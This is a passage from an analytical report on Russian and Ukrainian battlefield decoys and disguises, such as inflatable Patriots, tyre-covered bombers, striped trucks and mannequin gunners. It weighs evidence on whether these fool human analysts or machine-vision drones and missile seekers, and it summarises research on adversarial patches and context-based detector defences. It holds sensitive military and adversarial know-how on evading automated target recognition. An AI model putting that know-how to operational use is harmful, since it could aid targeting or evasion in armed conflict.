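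Alexander and Burlison argue for a lower standard, which they call medium fidelity. Such a decoy looks real from a reconnaissance drone at altitude, though closer inspection may expose it. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, so observers often can't see enough detail to recognize a fake. Even if an analyst notices the mistake after the strike, the decoy has given the real unit time to fire or move.

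Real Patriot units make the decoys more convincing by limiting their own radar and radio emissions. A decoy that transmits nothing would stand out if real units transmitted all the time, but they are mostly silent, so it blends in. The Ukrainians are making the real units resemble the decoys, which is cheaper than putting a transmitter in every wooden radar.

The Modern War Institute article mentions automatic recognition only briefly. Alexander and Burlison argue that armies need medium-fidelity decoys, backed by unit-level deception, because cheap attack drones, precise missiles and weapons with "automatic threat recognition" are spreading. They warn against trying to build a perfect decoy and against dismissing simpler ones as useless against modern surveillance. They expect jamming and limits on processing power and staff to hamper even an enemy better equipped than Russia.

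This supports building many affordable decoys, but it does not establish how much fidelity is needed to fool a recognizer. The article reports no tests of decoys against software, and it defines medium fidelity by what reconnaissance drones can distinguish at altitude. A recognizer might be easier to fool than the analyst viewing a drone's images, especially if its training images included no decoys. The seal detector, for example, labelled half of the plausible-looking boats as seals. But a recognizer might also respond to a difference that people overlook, such as the texture of plywood, so a maker cannot tell by looking at a decoy whether it will fool one.

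The British decoys, by contrast, were a response to Russia's improved drones and satellites, which can tell traditional inflatables from real equipment, according to Euromaidan Press. Both accounts could be right, because an attack drone on its final approach records much more detail than a distant drone with a poor video link. A decoy that only has to fool an operator at first look can be much cruder than one that must keep the operator convinced until impact.

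### How decoys change the share of strikes

The value of adding decoys depends on their number and on how often the enemy takes them for real vehicles. Let R be the number of real vehicles in an area and D the number of decoys. Let pR be the probability that the enemy reports a given real vehicle as a target, and pD the probability that it reports a given decoy as one. If each report leads to one strike, the expected share of strikes that fall on real vehicles is:

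share = R pR / (R pR + D pD)

In a hypothetical example, an army has 10 real vehicles and 20 decoys. The enemy reports 90 percent of the real vehicles and 60 percent of the decoys, and strikes everything it reports. Real vehicles then take 9 of the 21 strikes, or 43 percent. If the army hides its real vehicles better and the enemy reports only half of them, their share falls to 5 of 17, or 29 percent.

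But in the first case the enemy still strikes nine real vehicles, as many as it would have without the decoys. Decoys protect vehicles by using up something the enemy has little of, such as missiles or time. Suppose the enemy has only six missiles and picks targets at random from its reports. All six missiles would go to real vehicles if there were no decoys, but with the decoys an average of 2.6 would, or 1.8 if the real vehicles are also better hidden.

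An anonymous person involved in making decoys told Ukrainska Pravda that every fake Patriot destroyed means a real one spared. That is true only if the missile would otherwise have hit a real Patriot. The same source said that, according to unnamed military experts, proper use of decoys can cut equipment losses by 30 to 50 percent. That is possible, but it can't be checked without figures for the quantities in the formula.

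The formula also explains why armies may prefer many ordinary decoys to a few excellent ones. At the British ratio of 30 decoys to one real vehicle, if the enemy reported the real vehicle at a rate of 0.9 and each decoy at a rate of 0.05, the decoys would still attract an average of 1.5 strikes, compared with 0.9 for the real vehicle. More than three-fifths of the strikes would be wasted.

This advantage can disappear quickly if all the decoys have the same design. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and later founded a decoy developer, points out that a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known fake as fake. If the enemy in the first example learned to recognize the design and pD fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the share of strikes on real vehicles would rise from 43 to 82 percent. Overuse could also raise pR. Ukrainska Pravda's source warned that using decoys indiscriminately leads the enemy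 to scout more thoroughly, and that the enemy may then find the real vehicles too.

The setting can affect both rates. A good position and fresh tracks could raise pD, and parking a real launcher where nobody expects one could lower pR. Reports from Ukraine do not show how large either effect is. Metinvest's staff treat a decoy that survives too long as a sign that its design should change, but the Russians may not have seen it, may have recognized it as false, or may have had better uses for a missile. To learn how the setting matters, a maker would have to put the same design in several kinds of place and record what happened to each decoy.

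### Strike videos and competing claims

Strike videos show decoys that attracted fire but seldom show decoys that the enemy ignored, so collecting more of these videos would not give pD. The people who publish the videos also have reasons to misdescribe them. A Russian unit gains more credit for hitting a real launcher than a wooden one. Ukrainian officials have a reason to describe a real loss as a decoy, and manufacturers and volunteers want to show that their products work.

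In July 2024 Russia's defence ministry said that Iskander missiles had struck two Patriot launchers and a radar near the port of Yuzhne. The evening before, Ukraine's air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, had responded to videos of the attack by writing that the targets were decoys, according to Oman Daily Observer's *Russia claims to strike two Ukrainian Patriot systems* (2024). Each side would be expected to make the same claim whether the launchers were real or fake, so these statements alone do not establish which they were.

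Total claimed kills can be more informative than individual claims. In 2022 a US diplomat observed that Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the 16 the United States had sent, and the Pentagon said that all 16 were accounted for. Russia later claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. Alexander and Burlison think this shows that the decoys worked.

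If the Patriot totals count the same units, some Russian claims are wrong, but decoys are only one possible explanation. Officials could also have invented a strike, counted a damaged system as destroyed, or counted one system twice. In 2022, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said only that Russian forces "very well may be" overstating their results against HIMARS after hitting decoys.

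Figures also differ between reports. The 10 Kalibr missiles described by the Ukrainian official came over "a few weeks" in the Press Herald's text, but in the first week according to Ukrainska Pravda. In September 2023, Metinvest's spokesman told CNN that the Russians had destroyed "many hundreds" of its decoys. Ten days later, the Financial Times article put the number supplied at more than 250. The company may have counted repaired decoys more than once, or supplied well over 250, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

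The Telegraph found that Russia imported at least $121.8 million of goods from China under a customs code that includes inflatable military products. TechRadar notes that the code also covers camping equipment and sporting goods, so the total does not show how much Russia spent on decoys. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) nevertheless describes about €110 million of imports as inflatable fighter jets, helicopters, tanks and other weapons.

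Makers' claims about their decoys are no better as evidence. Portal Obronny's *Chińskie dmuchane atrapy na froncie na Ukrainie* reports that Gauss markets its products as combat-tested and able to imitate the heat and radio emissions of real equipment. Neither claim is backed by results a buyer could check. Pavlo Narozhny of Reaktyvna Poshta claims that one of his plywood M777 decoys, nicknamed Tolya, survived hits by at least 14 Lancet attack drones costing about $35,000 each. The story is believable because plywood is easy to repair, but it covers only one decoy, which its maker chose to talk about.

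### Who or what was deceived

Before a strike, software might flag an object in an image, an analyst might check it, a commander might order the attack, and an operator might guide the weapon. A strike on a decoy does not show which of these people believed it was real, or whether any software was involved.

Two more cases come mainly from decoy makers. Metinvest reported a Russian strike on its copy of a Malakhit radar. Militarnyi's *Invaders spend precision ammunition on Ukrainian weapon mock-ups* places the copy 55 kilometres behind the front. The company also said that Kh-35 missiles worth about €1 million hit a $1,000 radar decoy, possibly in the same strike. Talanov identified a rocket launcher in a Russian strike video as one of his inflatables.

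| Strike | Who identified the target as false | Who or what was deceived |
|---|---|---|
| HIMARS copies, 2022 | An anonymous Ukrainian official | Probably people watching drone video |
| Tank, June 2023 | A Ukrainian soldier in a video of the wreckage | Not established |
| Metinvest radar, 2023 | Its maker | Not established |
| Leopard 2A4 in Donetsk Oblast, 2024 | Forbes, from the strike video | Not established |
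| M270 rocket launcher, date not given | Its designer | Not established |
| Patriot launchers near Yuzhne, 2024 | Ukraine's air force commander, against Russia's claim | Not established, and the launchers may have been real |
| F-16 at Kanatove, January 2026 | Both sides | Possibly nobody |

Discussing the HIMARS copies, the official told the Post that a launcher was "like a VIP target" when drones found one. This suggests that the launcher's importance hurried the decision to fire and perhaps discouraged a second look. Neither this remark nor the Russian practice of sending positions from drones to ships shows whether an operator identified the launcher unaided.

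The mock F-16 is the best-documented case, but it gives the least support to the idea that a decoy fooled a machine. On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 attack drone struck what looked like an F-16 at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, nearly 200 kilometres from the front. Pro-Kremlin outlets presented the strike as a hit on a real fighter, according to Charter97's *ВСУ обманули россиян, заманив в ловушку с помощью F-16* (2026). The drone's own video contradicted that claim. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) points to drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. Info Eduard also notes a yellowed canopy and suggests that the target was either a mock-up or a decommissioned aircraft. Ukraine has several real but unflyable F-16s for training, so the decoy could also have been a real airframe.

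UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video* (2026) reports that the drone had a satellite link that let operators control it in real time, although the headline attributes the mistake to the drones. It also reports that the original post by Rubicon, the Russian unit responsible, called the target a mock-up for training ground crews. According to Soha's *Drone tấn công mô hình F-16* (2026), Russia's defence ministry said that reconnaissance had identified a full-size model before commanders ordered its destruction.

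The ministry could have invented this account to cover up an error. Rubicon published its post after the strike, by which time the unit could have studied the video. But its commanders may have wanted to destroy a training aid, remove a decoy or demonstrate the drone's range. If so, the aircraft clearly misled only those who believed the news reports.

A person and a recognizer might also judge the setting at Kanatove differently. If a detector had learned to associate aircraft with concrete, the airfield could make it more likely to label an apparent F-16 as an aircraft. The same setting would give a well-informed analyst reason to doubt that the F-16 was real, because Ukraine's air force had reportedly not used Kanatove since July 2022. One online observer also remarked that Ukraine never leaves its F-16s in the open like that.

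The clearest cases of deception involve people, some of them on the ground. A visiting Ukrainian commander asked who had ordered the M777s to a position where all the guns were decoys. A senior Ukrainian official asked what a HIMARS was doing at the company that had built the copy. Russian channels admitted that a fake Sentinel radar captured near Avdiivka was hard to recognize as fake even from the ground. These people were closer than any surveillance drone, so the decoys must have looked very realistic, but their reactions are little evidence of how a detector would classify the decoys from above.

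Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) thinks the aircraft painted on Russian airfields are probably meant to fool drones with simple image recognition (RUSI, *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*), but this is a judgement about the painters' purpose. Maurin acknowledges that little has been observed. He saw Russian soldiers respond to a fake radio call, but he calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

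A decoy may be useful even when nobody falls for it. Mind's *Metinvest launches production of fake military equipment* reports that one Ukrainian commander said his unit used decoys to locate Russian artillery and then attacked it. Talanov argues that moving a decoy creates doubt even after an operator has recognized it. According to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), Russia's inflatables are partly meant to make Ukraine use intelligence resources to check each target. Maurin suggests that a rejected decoy also takes up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity, though he calls this a hypothesis too. A decoy probably adds little work for the software, since a detector processes the whole image either way. But someone has to check each decoy the detector reports, so a detector that flags decoys readily could waste a lot of an analyst's time even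 if no strike follows.

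## Reports of disguises and false positions aimed at machine vision in Ukraine

Makers of inflatable and wooden decoy vehicles try to make them look real to people. Since 2023, Russian forces have also tried measures that would hardly deceive a person, such as laying car tyres on bombers and painting white stripes on army trucks. Many observers have concluded that these measures are meant to fool software. Whether they could work depends on how Ukrainian weapons process images.

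### Missile seekers and the Hornet drone

Some missiles find their target by comparing a camera image with a stored picture. In 2023 Ukraine adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official explained its guidance to The War Zone, an American defence news site, which reported the explanation in *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*. GPS brings the missile to a chosen location, where an infrared camera searches for a match to an image loaded before launch. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match. The Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles that Ukraine received from its allies use a similar method. Radio jamming hardly affects the search because the seeker detects infrared and sends out no signal.

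A seeker that works this way has not learned to associate bombers with concrete. The people who chose the location have already decided where a bomber is likely to be. The surroundings affect the match only if the stored picture includes them.

The Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a polystyrene body, is closer to the detectors in the patch experiments. Ukraine has used it since spring 2026 against trucks far behind the front. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL gives a reported price of $6,000, while the Telegraph, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, puts it at about $4,600. The Telegraph also says the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. The software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone reportedly dives at it on its own. One operator could therefore supervise several drones.

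Accounts differ on how autonomous the Hornet is. Russian military bloggers say that a version called the Hornet-2 can identify targets independently, and RFE/RL reports that some unnamed experts have suggested the Hornet can identify and strike targets entirely on its own. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human" and that AI may help with parts of the process. Brave1 repeated this in a 7 June post that appears in Darik News' *Русия използва камуфлаж от Първата световна война срещу украинските дронове (СНИМКИ)* (2026). *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, likewise describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators.

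Brave1 has an obvious interest in saying that people remain in control, but its statement is compatible with much of what the bloggers claim, because a drone can identify a truck by itself and still need a person to approve the strike. Even if the statement is true, a disguise could keep the software from flagging the truck, so that the operator never considers it, or cause the software to lose the truck during the dive.

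The Russian measures differ in what they change.

| Measure | Seen from | What it changes | Error it could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on aircraft | August 2023 | The target's appearance | Miss |
| Dark paint on warships | 2023 | The target's appearance | Miss |
| Aircraft outlines painted on airfields | 2023 | Adds a false target in an expected place | False alarm |
| Striped trucks | May 2026 | The target's appearance | Miss |
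| Roadside positions with dummy gunners | November 2026 | Adds a false target in an expected place | False alarm |

The painted aircraft and the dummy gunners come closest to exploiting scene context, because each puts a false target where an observer would expect a real one. None of the reported disguises or false positions uses a patch placed around the target.

### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed objects on top of bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base roughly 300 miles (480 kilometres) from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images revealed tyres on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 aircraft. The tyres lay along the upper fuselage and, on some of the Tu-95s, along the wings. Pictures of other aircraft types followed, including a Su-34 fighter-bomber.

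The War Zone inferred the tyres' purpose mainly from the timing. Ukraine had first used the land-attack Neptune on 23 August, against an air defence system in Crimea. Simple drones had repeatedly attacked Engels-2 before then, but no tyres had been seen there, which counts against the rival explanation that they were makeshift armour. Tyres could also break up an aircraft's outline in the infrared images that a Neptune's seeker uses.

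The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. The new Neptune had a claimed range of about 400 kilometres, too short to reach Engels-2 without modification, and Ukraine's allies did not allow it to fire Storm Shadow into Russia, so the crews would have been preparing for a threat that did not yet exist. The tyres may also have been armour that crews thought of only after several drone attacks. The War Zone called it likely that the tyres were meant to confuse machine vision but said their effect was unknown. It also noted that crews must remove the tyres before every flight and that tyres burn well.

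A year later, The War Zone treated the matter as settled in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), whose headline adds that the US military "confirms" this. The confirmation came from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. At a public discussion on 13 September 2024, recorded in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she gave the example of a plane seen from above with tyres on its wings, which "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying".

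That statement is about computer vision models in general. It names no model, test or Russian source, and does not mention infrared missile seekers, the subject of the headline. Moore clearly thought an adversary might use tyres against software, because she went on to imagine an enemy who replaces them with something else as soon as the software has adapted. But she was arguing that military users should be able to label new images and retrain a model quickly. Her remark supports the claim that tyres can cause misses, but it is much weaker evidence of why Russian crews put them there.

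Laboratory results make the general claim plausible. Adhikari's and Lian's teams found that even random noise on an aircraft lowered average precision, though by far less for some detectors than for others. Those detectors processed ordinary overhead pictures, so the results are weak evidence about a missile that compares infrared outlines.

### The strikes of June 2025

In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked aircraft at several Russian airfields with small drones launched from trucks. According to the official account, the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*, 117 drones attacked four airfields and destroyed 41 aircraft. Some of the aircraft in the service's video had tyres on them, according to a report with Associated Press analysis republished by This Is Tucson. SOFX's *Footage from Operation “SpiderWeb” Shows Ukrainian Drones Striking Russian Tu-95s and A-50s*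 (2025) includes a still of a drone's target, a Tu-22 bomber partly covered with tyres.

The video shows that drones reached at least some aircraft with tyres on them, but it cannot establish that software recognized those aircraft. According to the Security Service, an operator and AI flew the drones jointly, and the AI followed a planned route if the signal failed. Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025) quotes the service's description of "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention". An operator who could see a bomber on the screen could steer towards it whether or not it had tyres on it.

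TechUkraine's *Operation Pavutyna* (2025) states that the drones' AI was "reportedly" trained to recognize targets using retired bombers, including some in a museum at Poltava. Those bombers were presumably not covered in tyres. If the report is right and the AI alone chose a tyre-covered aircraft, the tyres would have failed against a recognizer trained on uncovered aircraft. But nobody has published a record of which drones the AI was guiding when they struck.

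The drones also viewed the aircraft from a different angle. They flew over and under the planes, and Janes (2025), the defence intelligence company, describes one flying beneath a cruise missile under a Tu-95MS's wing. From there, tyres on top of the wing are hardly visible. A disguise meant for a missile that looks down from a distance could be useless against a drone a few metres away and still work against the missile.

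Counts of losses do not settle the question either, because they do not distinguish aircraft with tyres from those without. The Associated Press analysis of satellite photographs found seven destroyed bombers at Belaya. Radar imagery examined by Janes showed four destroyed bombers and a transport aircraft at Olenegorsk, which the Security Service calls Olenya. Together, these counts cover 12 aircraft at two of the four bases. To estimate the effect of the tyres, an analyst would need to know how many aircraft of each kind the drones approached, how many they hit, and whether a person or the software chose the aim point. The proportion of tyre-covered aircraft in the Security Service's video cannot replace these data, because the service selected the footage it released.

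### Dark hulls and painted aircraft

Before the tyres appeared, Russia's Black Sea Fleet had darkened large parts of some warships' hulls, around the time that Ukraine began using Storm Shadow missiles in 2023. The War Zone thinks the fleet very likely wanted to break up the ships' outlines and keep the missile's seeker from finding a match. It describes the paint as formulated to suppress infrared, which matters because Storm Shadow uses an infrared camera in its final search. Ordinary black paint could make a ship look shorter to the eye but leave much of its infrared outline intact. The purpose is again an inference from timing, and The War Zone presents the effect only as "the idea".

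The painted aircraft have the opposite aim. A satellite photograph from 2023 shows outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to a real Tu-95 with tyres on top. The War Zone also describes a painted submarine at a naval base, with a false version of the tower that rises from a submarine's hull.

Three sources suggest that the outlines were meant to fool a machine, but they differ on which one. Justin Bronk of RUSI says the outlines are "likely" meant to divert Ukrainian one-way attack drones with simple cameras. The War Zone suggests imaging seekers, and RFE/RL mentions missiles. In 2023 The War Zone found no proof that Ukraine's long-range drones could home in on a target by its image, so the drones Bronk describes may have been a threat that Russia expected but had not yet faced.

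Tyres and painted outlines could reinforce each other. An outline on the concrete might match a seeker's stored image of an ordinary Tu-95 better than a real aircraft covered in tyres does. A missile that might otherwise abort might then fly into empty tarmac, losing the chance to find a better match later on the real aircraft. This follows from The War Zone's description of the guidance, but no report describes a missile striking an outline.

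A flat outline also has no height or shadow for a recognizer to use. In infrared it shows up only if the paint heats or radiates differently from the concrete, and it cannot imitate a warm engine. A simple visible-light camera that examines shapes from directly above would be the easiest to fool, which fits Bronk's suggestion.

Whether the outlines exploit scene context also depends on the recognizer. A detector that had learned to associate aircraft with airfields might score a crude outline higher on tarmac than in a meadow. An image-matching missile would find the outline because someone had programmed it to search that airfield. The location helps the decoy in both cases, but only the detector relies on background in the sense that the image experiments measured. Running a detector on pictures of the same outline painted on an airfield and on an ordinary car park would distinguish the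 two effects.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns began to circulate. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two makes, Ural and KAMAZ, and two designs, one with mostly straight stripes and the other with leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. It appeared while Ukraine was stepping up strikes on supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Tochnyi, a group that analyses public footage, had located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Vesti.bg.

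Russian sources have stated a purpose for the stripes, but not for the tyres. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which reposts a France 24 article, quotes a Russian military blogger who said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. Another blogger specifically mentioned the Hornet drone. Bloggers do not speak for the army, but they may know the units that paint the trucks. One of the bloggers thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms and wrote that only combat would show whether it worked.

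The pattern resembles the dazzle camouflage that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917 to make it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* cites Ukrainian critics who argue that the pattern is practically pointless against machine vision, which works on different principles. Their criticism means that any success at sea is not evidence that the paint works on trucks, but a pattern designed for another purpose can still disrupt a detector that wasn't trained on it.

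Two specialists told RFE/RL that a detector may have learned to recognize Russian trucks partly by dark green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the invasion. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy expects the new patterns to affect the detector's performance if they are missing from its training data. He added that designers would not simply make the detector more tolerant, because someone who trains it on military buses does not want it to report school buses. A military detector must therefore accept only a narrow range of appearances, which makes it easier for a vehicle with an unfamiliar pattern to fall outside that range.

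Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation and AI at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". He believes it may work better than many people realize, but that no single design would work for long. People can recognize the vehicles immediately, but the classifier would need thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint again. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might already be such a change, but they probably appeared too early, since Newdick's article of 1 June, published only days after the first pictures, already shows both stripes and swirls.

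Neither specialist reported a test on the software in Ukrainian drones. The closest measurement is Quaranta's, in which covering drones with tiles of random noise lowered recall for all three detectors. Like the stripes, the tiles were not computed to fool a detector. But Quaranta's targets were small drones against the sky, whereas a painted truck still has its wheels, cab and shadow and is still on a road. If the detector relies on context such as the road, the stripes could have less effect on a highway than in a field.

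### Why the stripes may not matter

A striped truck is much easier for a person to spot than a dark green one, so Newdick considers the paint useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. He suggests that the paint is meant to hide the truck while the drone searches by itself, whereas one of the Russian bloggers spoke of the Hornet's final approach. To go unnoticed during the search, the truck must not resemble anything the detector knows. In the final approach, however, the software probably follows an object that the operator has already selected, and bold markings that move with the truck might even make it easier to follow.

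An invented example shows how much depends on the operator's attention. Suppose the software flags a truck with probability f, and the operator notices an unflagged truck with probability u. The truck then comes to the operator's attention with probability f + (1 − f)u.

| Operator and truck | f | u | Truck comes to the operator's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several drones, plain truck | 0.8 | 0.2 | 84% |
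| Several drones, striped truck | 0.4 | 0.2 | 52% |
| Several drones, striped truck that catches the eye | 0.4 | 0.6 | 76% |
| One drone, plain truck | 0.8 | 0.9 | 98% |
| One drone, striped truck | 0.4 | 0.9 | 94% |

The paint halves the software's success in every striped case, but it gives the truck much protection only when the operator is busy and the stripes do not attract attention. With several drones, the paint would backfire if the operator noticed more than 73 percent of the striped trucks that the software missed. Brave1's assurance that a person authorizes every strike would be true in every case in the table, since the operator cannot authorize an attack on a truck that nobody has noticed.

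Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging, which records heat. Newdick makes the same point, especially for longer infrared wavelengths. Defense Express wrote that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. Nick Reynolds of RUSI was more cautious, saying the result would also depend on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat signature. White stripes absorb less sunlight than dark ones, so a truck parked in the sun might show a faint thermal pattern, though its hot engine would still be visible.

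Ukraine could also train its software to recognize the stripes. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects Ukraine to update its algorithms once it has encountered enough striped trucks. Newdick adds that a drone could search for the pattern itself, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. Marijan warns that software trained too strongly on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Civilian vehicles share the roads that these drones search. Measuring how well retraining works requires experiments, and Brave1's spokesperson said only that Ukraine was adapting continuously.

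UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, dismissed the paint on Army TV on 3 June. He said, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", and was confident that the paint would not prevent his side from burning the trucks.

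That may well be true for crews who watch a single drone's video from launch to impact, as in the lower rows of the table. But Kolesnyk was talking about whether drones can strike a striped truck, and the paint's most likely benefit is that the software never flags the truck. He spoke within about a week of the first pictures and gave no figures. He also had good reason to discourage the Russians from painting more trucks, whether or not the paint worked.

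### Dummy gunners beside the road

Russian forces had guarded their supply roads against drones with mobile fire teams, often armed with machine guns on pickup trucks. Ukrainian drones then attacked the teams too. In early November 2026, the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published pictures of fake teams. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes improvised roadside positions with mannequins in military gear. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026), which relays The Moscow Times, also reports dugouts with mannequins inside and pickups with mock machine guns.

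Many outlets carried the story, but most of their evidence comes from the same channel. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* (2026) reports that its video is 12 seconds long. The article also cites NEXTA, another news channel, for the claim that soldiers mount mock machine guns on old vehicles.

The stated purpose also comes from Exilenova+, whose analysts wrote that the positions were "likely" meant to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. Focus' *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* (2026) points out that this is the analysts' assumption. UNN's headline states as fact that the mannequins are there to deceive AI-powered drones, but the article's text calls this likely and says there are no reliable data on how well the tactic works.

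Dummies can also serve purposes unrelated to software. GeekWeek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* suggests that they could make a stretch of road seem better defended than it is, and so take up Ukrainian commanders' time. A drone operator who believes a fire team is there might also take a longer route. Mannequins had also appeared earlier in the war. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* relays a Telegraph report about mannequins in a wood, one of them apparently holding a rocket launcher. The Telegraph thought they were most likely meant to attract small attack drones by deceiving the human pilots, who fly them by watching the drones' video.

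The new positions fit the idea of a false target in an expected place, because real teams stand beside the same highways and the pickup and gunner make each other more believable. A detector might also have learned from earlier strike footage to associate these roads with military vehicles. But it could also flag the pickup from its appearance alone. A recognizer trained only on vehicles would have no label for a mannequin in a dugout and would probably not flag it.

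Mannequins also do not move. Newdick describes a possible use of drones whose software distinguishes moving vehicles from still ones, to avoid wasting an attack on a wreck. Such software would treat an old pickup with plastic gunners much like any other abandoned vehicle, however well its owners had chosen the roadside. An operator who reviews a single still image before authorizing the strike would have less information, and might approve an attack that a few more seconds of video would have stopped.

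## Tests of defences and analysts' assessments

A defender can train a detector to rely less on backgrounds, or use backgrounds to check its detections. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on everyday photographs, and have also tested ways of removing patches. These defences usually either reduce accuracy on ordinary images or produce false warnings.

### Training a detector to use less context

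Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, first tested an attack. They computed one patch for each of the 20 object classes in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and placed it in the top-left corner of the pictures. Each patch covered less than 6 percent of the image and did not touch any object of the class it was meant to hide. On new pictures, the patches lowered YOLOv2's mean average precision (AP) from 76.9 to 56.2 percent. For aeroplanes, AP fell from 79 to 30 percent.

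Saha and colleagues conclude that the patches exploit the detector's use of context. But the patches do not change the kind of scene, and in a related test a white square or random noise in the same corner had almost no effect. The computed pixels can affect detections elsewhere in the picture because YOLOv2's receptive fields span all of it. The corner patch is therefore more like the patterned sheet under an aircraft than like a vehicle in an odd place. An adversary on the ground can't choose where the corner of a satellite image will fall.

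Their main defence adds a term to the training loss. For each detected object, the program calculates how strongly the object's score depends on each position in one of the network's intermediate grids. With y for the score and A for the numbers in that grid, where k counts the layers of numbers at position (i, j), the influence of that position is:

β_ij = Σ_k |∂y/∂A_k,ij|

The program divides these values by their total so that they add up to 1, then rewards the network for the share that lies inside the object's box. The extra term is −0.6 if 60 percent of the influence comes from inside the box, and −1, the lowest possible value, if all of it does. Training therefore pushes the detector to identify each object by what is in its box.

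Saha and colleagues compared this method with several others, and computed new patches against each version of the detector.

| Version of YOLOv2 | Mean AP, ordinary images | Mean AP, with corner patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Rewarded for influence inside the box | 76.1% | 64.8% |
| Trained on objects pasted into other scenes | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Later layers cannot combine neighbouring positions | 59.6% | 59.6% |
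| Trained on images with patches | 70.5% | 50.5% |

The main defence lowered the score on ordinary images by less than one point and recovered about two-fifths of the loss caused by the patch. The patch did not affect the version whose later layers could not combine neighbouring positions, but that version scored 17 points lower even without the patch.

Results varied widely between classes. For aeroplanes, training on pasted objects gave an AP of 71 percent under attack, compared with 51 percent for the main defence, and did not reduce performance on ordinary images. That result comes from only 68 test pictures. The main defence lowered AP on ordinary pictures of sheep and potted plants by about 5 points each.

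The average drop in performance, though small, may be larger on overhead images. A car only 10 pixels long has little detail inside its box, so losing the surroundings could hurt detection more. The defence also leaves in some background, because a rectangular box around an aircraft includes the ground between the wings and the tail, where a patterned sheet would still be visible. The defence does not limit the influence of a patch on the aircraft itself.

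### Checking whether an object fits its scene

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses context to expose an attack. In its main example, stickers on a stop sign make a detector label it a speed limit sign. The stickers do not change the zebra crossing or the rest of the junction, where a speed limit sign would be out of place.

Their system, called SCEME, checks the reports of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then labels them. It works as follows:

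1. SCEME connects each proposed region to all the others and to the image as a whole.
2. It describes the region by its own features and by how information from the other regions and the scene modifies them. Li and colleagues call this description a context profile.
3. A small network compresses the profile and tries to reconstruct it. There is a separate network for each label, trained only on profiles from unaltered images.
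4. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SCEME flags the region as suspicious.

One of these small networks learns what ordinary background looks like. If a patch makes Faster R-CNN label a vehicle as background, the vehicle's profile should still differ from that of real background, so SCEME can flag it.

Li and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random altered region gets a higher error than a random unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against sticker-like patterns meant to hide objects, SCEME scored 0.976 on PASCAL VOC and 0.968 on COCO. A version that used only each region's own features scored 0.964 and 0.954, so most of this success did not depend on the explicit context check, though those features already contain some context.

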